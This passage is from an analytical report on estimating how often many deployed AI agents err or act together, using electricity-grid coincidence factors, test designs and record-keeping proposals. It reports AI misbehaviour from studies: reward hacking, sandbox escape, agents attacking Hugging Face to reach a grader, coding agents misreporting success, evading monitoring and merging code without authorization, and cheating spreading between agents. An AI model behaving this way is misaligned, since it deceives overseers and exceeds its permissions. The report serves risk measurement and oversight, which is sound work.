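Model family may be a weak basis for the split. In a panel of 15 models from nine families, Chen found that errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixed set of questions, and at 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Tieman and Markou warn that counting providers or model families can overstate how diverse a system is, and recommend estimating how similarly the models behave. A deployer could do so by giving every model the same test inputs and grouping those that respond alike, much as Gálvez and colleagues grouped customers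 by when they draw power.

### The nearest published measures

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) come closest in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They model the harm done by each agent in a fleet as the sum of a common shock, such as a bad model update, and a random part specific to that agent. They calculate the average harm per agent in the worst few percent of cases. Suppose the common shock has a 1 percent chance of occurring and does $100 of harm per agent. The expected harm from the shock is $1 per agent, but the average in the worst 5 percent of cases is $20. As the fleet grows, the random parts average out, but the $20 stays the same.

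They also define an index equal to the harm that agents could do in a given state of the world minus the harm that controls can prevent or reverse. Both terms change in a crisis, when agents do more and reviewers are overwhelmed. Applied loosely to the refund desk and measured in refunds, the index is 100 − 200 = −100 per window on an ordinary day and 2,920 − 200 = 2,720 while the notice is in force.

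An agent coincidence factor calculated from records would supply the first term of the index's subtraction. Nagaraj and Lee have no such records. Their numbers are illustrative, and they call calibration the central open problem.

Other published measures cover parts of the construction:

- *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines a "cascade failure probability", the chance that compromising one agent makes at least a given fraction of a swarm fail. It is an exceedance probability for contagion only, and would miss the refund notice, which reaches every instance directly.
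- *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) has a "coincidence probability", but it is the chance that two people's outputs fall into the same category of ideas. It concerns pairs and has no time window.
- Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, classify the risks, using a smart electricity grid as one of two scenarios. Their classification is qualitative.

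### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

Harm may not add up the way power does, because the harm from a refund depends on how the company handles it. The coincidence factor is 30 percent under either of two policies, but the harm differs. If the company holds every refund until someone checks it, the notice causes two days of delays. If the company pays any refund the desk has not checked within 15 minutes, the notice costs it about $850,000 in mistaken refunds, assuming $40 each.

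The factor can still estimate the load on one absorber, and someone has to separately estimate the damage from an overload, as engineers do for transformers. Different kinds of harm need separate factors. Nagaraj and Lee likewise never add or subtract across types of harm, because a privacy breach and a financial loss have no common unit. They also drop the subtraction for irreversible harm and limit its probability instead. For an irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a file, the exceedance probability with f set close to zero is therefore more useful than the peak.

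Rare failures have no meaningful individual peak. A household reaches a peak every day, but an instance may never make a certain mistake, and then its peak is zero. If each instance acts at most once per window, the electrical denominator is the number of instances that have acted at least once, which grows with the length of the record. On an ordinary day, the electrical formula would give the refund instances a factor of 28 percent after the first hour and 2 percent after 24 hours, although their behavior did not change. Dividing by all the instances avoids this problem, but it makes N resemble installed load more than metered demand.

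Reliability engineers use rates for failures that are too rare to count in windows. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes their usual measure of dependence, the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures caused by events that disable the whole group. Suppose each of 10,000 instances fails once in 10,000 windows and the beta factor is 5 percent. Independent failures then average about one per window, and all 10,000 fail together about once in six years. The paper also shows that, like ρ, a beta factor calculated from pairs does not determine how often larger groups fail at once.

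Updates are a harder problem because a new model version or instruction can change all 10,000 instances in the same minute and make the old factor out of date, while the appliances on a street change over years. The best response is to remeasure the same-input share before each change and introduce the change in stages. If the company had sent its notice to 100 instances first, they would have issued about 29 refunds in the first window instead of the usual one. Central control also makes repairs faster. A utility cannot reprogram its customers' kettles, but Waymo responded to its backlog with updates that give every car information about power outages.

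This reply works only if the test inputs resemble the ones that cause failures. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures among their 48 programs to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The programs spanned 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and each had passed 200 random tests before the main trial. It would be better to test a notice with cases written around its ambiguous phrases than with a sample of ordinary conversations.

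Agents may also react to the measure. People don't time their cooking around a transformer's rating, but agents that learn of a limit or a check can plan around it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read that a grader would inspect how they obtained their answers. Of the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it. Deployers can reduce this risk by enforcing limits in systems that the agents cannot change, such as the payment system in the refund example, and by preventing agents from accessing the records used to calculate the factor.

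Agents can make the peak larger by reacting to one another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, which multiplies the average by 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.2 on calm days and 0.6 under time pressure, the average harm doubles under pressure, even if every agent runs a different model. Tests of isolated copies would not show this increase, so the deployer has to test more than one group of agents that can communicate.

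*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* shows how to separate the effect of communication from chance. Its baseline is the average difference, over 1,000 random splits, between two groups of 720 agents that cannot see one another's choices. It then compares communicating groups of the same size against that baseline.

A high peak in the records does not prove contagion either. Most agents on the message board joined the attack within a day. In Graber's model, the surge came mainly from a few agents posting discoveries that made attacking more attractive to each reader separately, rather than from agents copying one another. Copying would produce the same load, but restricting what agents can post would address a surge caused by posted discoveries, while hiding how many others have joined would not.

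Finally, agreement is sometimes correct. If the notice had announced a genuine recall covering 30 percent of customers, the company would want every instance to issue the refund, and the desk would receive just as many refunds. The factor measures load, not error, so the company would have to count mistakes separately. Making the instances less alike would be the wrong remedy for a recall, because some customers would not get money they were owed. The company could instead approve every refund and spread the payments over several days, much as random start times spread out car charging without reducing the energy each car receives.

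## Data needed to estimate coincidence among deployed agents

A company can test copies of its own instances before it sends those instances a notice. To estimate coincidence among agents run by many companies, an analyst needs records held by others. Safety tests are the nearest public substitute. In these tests, a developer or an outside firm runs a model through prepared scenarios and publishes how often it misbehaves.

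The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI-testing startup Gray Swan, includes a test of reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

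### What an average rate leaves out

The table shows three very different ways to get an average of 4 percent over 25 scenarios. It uses the earlier formula for yes-or-no actions, ρ = Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)), and assumes that all 1,000 of a deployer's instances meet the worst scenario at once.

| How the 4% arises | Correlation ρ between instances | Instances that cheat in the worst scenario |
|---|---|---|
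| Every scenario at 4% | 0 | about 40 |
| Five scenarios at 20%, the others at 0% | 0.17 | about 200 |
| One scenario at 100%, the others at 0% | 1 | 1,000 |

The margin of error is a hint about which case applies. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. If Gray Swan calculated it by resampling whole scenarios, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the observed rates of the 25 scenarios have a standard deviation of about 8.4 points. ρ would then be 0.18 or less. It could also be zero, because with only five runs per scenario, a uniform rate of 4.1 percent would produce this much spread by chance. If the interval treats every run as independent, we can't infer anything about ρ from its width.

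Results for each scenario would settle the question. Faisal writes that Gray Swan publishes its data by model and by environment, and that the 25 scenarios fall into 11 environments. Suppose an environment has three scenarios, and every copy cheats in one and none cheat in the other two. The environment's rate would be 33 percent, even though the copies behave identically in each scenario. Differences between environments therefore set only a lower limit on ρ. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, so deployers cannot check whether their own agents meet similar situations.

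Anthropic's Siren test has many more scenarios. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes (isolated environments that limit the files and networks an agent can reach), with something useful just outside each one. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that the test covered six models and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios in 26 environments. The newer models reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios.

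The same article describes a separate test of more than 1,800 scenarios, in which Claude Mythos 5 used outside material 39 percent of the time and Mythos 5.2 only 3.1 percent. With one run per scenario, 3.1 percent would be about 56 scenarios. It would take repeated runs to tell whether Mythos 5.2 uses outside material every time in those 56 scenarios or only occasionally in many hundreds.

One result in Siren bears directly on coincidence. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about costs changed the rate by at most 6 points. Deployers often give all their instances the same instructions, so one sentence in those instructions could change the rate across a whole fleet.

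*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, running each combination once and auditing all 1,518 records. A single run per combination can show that many models cheated on the same task, but not whether a model always cheats on that task or did so by chance. Counts are also hard to compare when models have different numbers of runs. NIST, the US standards agency, found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 used an online solution to a cybersecurity task and one case for o3, but it had repeated the 40 tasks a different number of times for each model, so the model with more runs had more chances to be counted.

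An average failure rate can also hide overlap between models' failures. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes public contests in which people tried to make 50 agents from ten developers break their rules. The success rate per chat was again about 4 percent, but 15 to 50 percent of successful attacks also worked on other models. If the models' failures were unrelated, an attack that worked on one would work on another only about 4 percent of the time. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because many chats are failed first attempts, while a transferred attack is a finished message.

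Attack success also depends on the attacker. In Gray Swan's published contest figures, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 percent succeeded. About a quarter of the participants accounted for all the successes. If a few skilled attackers targeted an agent fleet in the same hour, their success rate would therefore be much higher than the average.

### Observations of agents at work

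Designers choose test scenarios, so agents' average behavior in them may not match their behavior when working for customers. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions, some from a public dataset and some from the own work of Transluce, a research organization. The agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. Some agents merged code changes without authorization or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved them.

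Each behavior therefore appears in about 170 sessions. Florida requires utilities to be accurate within 10 percent at 90 percent confidence, which would take about 13,000 independent sessions for a behavior this rare, so Zhang's averages come fairly close to a utility's standard. Estimating coincidence requires a much denser sample. If the 8,600 sessions were spread evenly over 100 days, a 15-minute window would contain about one session, and an analyst could not see two agents make the same mistake in the same window.

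User reports have broader coverage, but the number of sessions behind them is unknown. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts and uses a language model to sort them into categories. Of these, 121 are rated severe. Nobody has verified the reports. A jump in one month could come from an update that changed many agents at once, an increase in the number of people using agents, or a widely read complaint that prompted others to post theirs. The site groups its severity ratings by month, which is too coarse to isolate an event that lasted two hours.

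Developers can search far larger records. After three incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches. The first covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the models might have had internet access, but it missed a set that also had access, including one transcript with a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

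Four incidents in 481 million is a rate of one in 120 million. That rate is a poor guide to coincidence because the incidents had a common cause. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet while their instructions described a simulation. The relevant denominator is the number of runs with that fault. The records also come from Anthropic's own tests, training environments and similar work, so they contain no information about how customers' agents behave.

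Outsiders have occasionally seen such records. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the attack on Hugging Face. The agent counts discussed earlier for that attack depend on this kind of access. Redwood Research adds that the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task unintentionally. Without a record of each agent's task, an analyst would see many similar agents but could not tell what started their behavior.

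A model update is the clearest case of a change that reaches many instances at once. Anthropic's Claude Fable has filters that block high-risk requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that early tests of Fable 5.2 in three Anthropic products produced about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60 percent fewer for cybersecurity and about 40 percent fewer for biology. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. If customers' requests stayed the same, the update would therefore cut the number of requests passed to those two models by around half.

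These observations do not measure the main quantities. No provider appears to publish the number of agent actions per minute, the times of day when agents are busiest, or the share of customers whose agents made the same error in the same hour. Providers already hold much of the data needed to calculate them.

### What a record would have to contain

The table lists the fields that an analyst would need to calculate the measures defined earlier.

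| Field | What it is for | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of instances running in each window | The denominator N | Model provider, deployer |
| Scheduled time and actual time of the action | Finding the peak window | Deployer, and the system that receives the action |
| Version of the model that replied | Splitting the peak by family | Model provider |
| Deployer | Separating one company's mistake from a general one | Model provider |
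| Shared instructions and tools | Finding common causes | Deployer; the provider processes the text |
| Type of input | Same-input share | Deployer |
| Messages read from other agents | Separating contagion from common cause | Deployer |
| Action | The numerator | Bank, exchange, software host or other receiving system |
| Outcome | Separating correct agreement from error | Customer, reviewer |

The first field is easy to forget because logs usually record events and omit instances that did nothing. Scheduled and actual times belong in separate fields because a scheduler that delays each hourly task by a random few minutes can flatten the peak without changing any agent's decision. If the provider later removed the delay, a coincidence factor based on actual times alone would be too low.

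Model names can misrepresent how varied a population of agents is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a record that listed them as two families would overstate the population's variety. A record that listed a fleet as running only Fable would understate it, because Fable's fallback sends blocked cybersecurity requests to another model. Only a record of which model replied would show this.

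*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows why the record must include what agents read from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. An analyst who had only a log of actions would see clusters of cheating agents and might blame their shared model rather than what they read from their neighbors.

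The log must include failed and rejected actions as well as successful ones, because most agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected". It must also cover earlier tasks, because the influence carried over to new ones. On a new problem where no agent had yet posted anything, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

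No single party holds all these fields, and each party has reasons not to share what it holds. Customers' conversations are private, and a deployer's instructions may be the most valuable part of its product. The deployer's counts would also show competitors how much business it does.

Short retention periods also limit the available data. According to Spokes Wiki's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic announcement)*, a third-party summary, Anthropic introduced a policy in June 2026 of keeping traffic for its most capable class of models for 30 days, for safety purposes only, and then deleting it in almost all cases. An event that occurs once a year has about an 8 percent chance of falling within any given 30 days. Deleting the text protects customers, and a provider could still measure coincidence if it first saved counts of running instances and of each kind of action for every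 15-minute window.

A provider can match deployers' instructions without anyone reading them by converting each text into a fingerprint, a short code that is always the same for the same text and does not reveal it. Two companies that copied a popular template would have the same code, but changing one word produces a completely different code, so fingerprints find only exact copies. To match similar instructions, a provider that already processes the text could sort them into numbered groups and keep the group number.

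Coincidence is harder to estimate when agents lack identifiers. A bank or an exchange records the time, type and size of each action, but it may not know that an agent acted or which model the agent ran. Robinhood can count its agentic accounts because it keeps them separate from others. When an agent logs in with its owner's password, the login doesn't distinguish the agent from the owner.

### Many inputs before many runs

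Until such records exist, deployers and outside testers have to estimate coincidence from tests of their own. The main decision is how to divide a limited number of runs between different inputs and repetitions of the same input. With m inputs and k runs of each, the variance of the estimated rate is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (m × k)

The middle term is Kish's design effect, with inputs rather than households as the clusters. For a fixed total number of runs, it increases with each additional repetition per input.

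Suppose that one input in 100 makes every copy act, and that each copy has a 3 percent chance of acting on any other input. The average rate is about 4 percent, and ρ is 0.24. The table shows five ways to allocate 1,000 runs to this population.

| Inputs × runs of each | Standard error of the 4% rate | Equivalent independent runs | Chance that the test includes a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.6 points | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
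| 500 × 2 | 0.7 points | 804 | 99% |
| 200 × 5 | 0.9 points | 506 | 87% |
| 50 × 20 | 1.5 points | 177 | 39% |
| 10 × 100 | 3.1 points | 40 | 10% |

One run per input gives the best estimate of the average but no estimate of ρ, because the data include no second copy's response to the same input. Two runs per input are enough to estimate ρ. The share of inputs on which both copies act, minus p², estimates the variance of θ, and the earlier formula then converts that variance to ρ.

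A second stage can then find the highest θ. In the 500 × 2 design, at least one copy would act on about 34 inputs: the five triggers and about 29 others where a copy acted by chance. Running each of the 34 twenty more times would take about 680 runs. If all twenty copies act on an input, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its θ is above 86 percent. The whole procedure takes fewer than 1,700 runs and finds the triggers. A test of 50 inputs with 34 runs each would take about as many runs but miss the triggers three times in five.

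Rarer triggers require many more inputs. If a joint event occurs on one input in 2,000, the chance of missing it in n random inputs is (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 5,990. A tester therefore needs about 6,000 inputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the event at least once. Running 600 inputs ten times each also takes 6,000 runs but gives only a 26 percent chance. Estimating the event's frequency to within 20 percent would take about 96 occurrences, or about 192,000 inputs.

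These figures assume that the inputs are independent draws. A busy fleet handles 6,000 conversations within minutes, but if they all depend on the same company notice, they count as one draw of the notice. If one morning notice in 2,000 causes a joint error and the company sends one a day, it would take 16 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the error.

Targeted sampling reduces the number of inputs needed to observe a joint event. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs refer to a new company notice, that 5 percent of those make every instance act, and that other inputs never do. The joint event then occurs once in 2,000 inputs overall. A tester who samples only inputs about notices needs 59 of them, while random sampling needs 6,000. Multiplying the rate among notices by their 1 percent share, which comes from the deployer's logs, gives the rate in ordinary work. The method depends on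 guessing correctly which inputs trigger joint events, and a wrong guess can make these events seem rarer than they are. Scenario studies can help testers guess. For example, the smart-grid scenario of Darius and colleagues includes herding among trading agents and tacit collusion in the energy market.

### Rollouts and pooled counts

Prewritten test inputs cannot cover everything customers do, but a staged rollout uses the customers' own inputs. The deployer gives a new model or instruction to a random subset of its instances and leaves the rest unchanged. Both groups run during the same hours, so a storm or a news story affects both, and the difference between them measures the effect of the update.

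The refund company needs about 2,300 conversations in each part of the split to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent in the share that end in a refund, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. With 10,000 instances, it could collect them in a single 15-minute window if it updated a quarter of its instances. A random split would also make figures such as the 55 percent drop in Fable's blocks easier to interpret, because a change in what people asked could partly explain the drop unless the two versions received comparable requests.

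A one-day rollout tests the update only against that day's inputs, so it will probably miss a trigger that appears once a month. Agents on the old and new versions also must not exchange messages, because those on the old version could pick up the new version's behavior and make the update look harmless. In Vaid's networks, contact with a single cheating neighbor mattered more than any difference a deployer would usually test for. Where agents communicate, the deployer should assign whole groups to one version or the other and count each group as one observation.

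Neither method measures what happens when many companies' agents act together. Providers would have to pool their counts to measure that. Each would report how many instances were running and how many acted in every time window, for each kind of action. The windows have to start at the same moment for all providers because their agents, like electricity customers, can peak at different times. Adding up the separate peaks would then overstate the combined load.

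The amount of data is manageable. A year has 35,040 windows of 15 minutes, so three providers reporting ten kinds of action would produce about a million rows, with no conversation text. A joint event that affects one window in 2,000 would appear in about 17 windows a year. These may not be separate events, since a single bad notice can affect eight windows. An analyst should therefore count episodes rather than windows when estimating how often such events occur.

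Providers would also have to agree on what counts as an action. If one counted every attempted order and another counted only completed ones, their combined total would not be meaningful. An outside body would probably have to write the definitions and add up the figures, because the providers are competitors and the totals reveal their market shares.

### What financial authorities have proposed

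Financial supervisors are the public bodies closest to collecting such data, because they already receive information from the firms they oversee. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators in the largest economies, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report lists indicators that national authorities could track, including how much firms depend on outside AI suppliers and how concentrated those suppliers are. It includes data gaps and the lack of common definitions among the obstacles to monitoring.

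The scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* in December 2025. It lists model uniformity among the features of AI that could amplify a crisis. Its proposals include labels on financial products that use AI and better circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading after a sharp fall.

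Data on dependence record how many agents run on each family of models, but not what those agents do. They can still set an upper limit on coincidence. If 4,500 of the 10,000 agent accounts in a market run on one family, a fault confined to that family can put at most 45 percent of the accounts on the same side of the market. A planner with no record of the accounts' behavior would have to assume that all 4,500 act together, as the Dutch planners assume for heat pumps on a cold evening.

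Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends monitoring behavior as well. It advises treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning, because a shared error looks like independent confirmation. Monitors would need a baseline, since agents also agree unanimously on easy questions. The repeated runs described above could show how often a family's copies normally agree on a type of input, and a supervisor could investigate when agreement goes well beyond that rate.

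Exchanges and brokers in securities markets already record the time, size and direction of every order. If brokers also recorded which accounts an agent controls and which model version it runs, a supervisor could calculate the coincidence factor for each model family from past orders.
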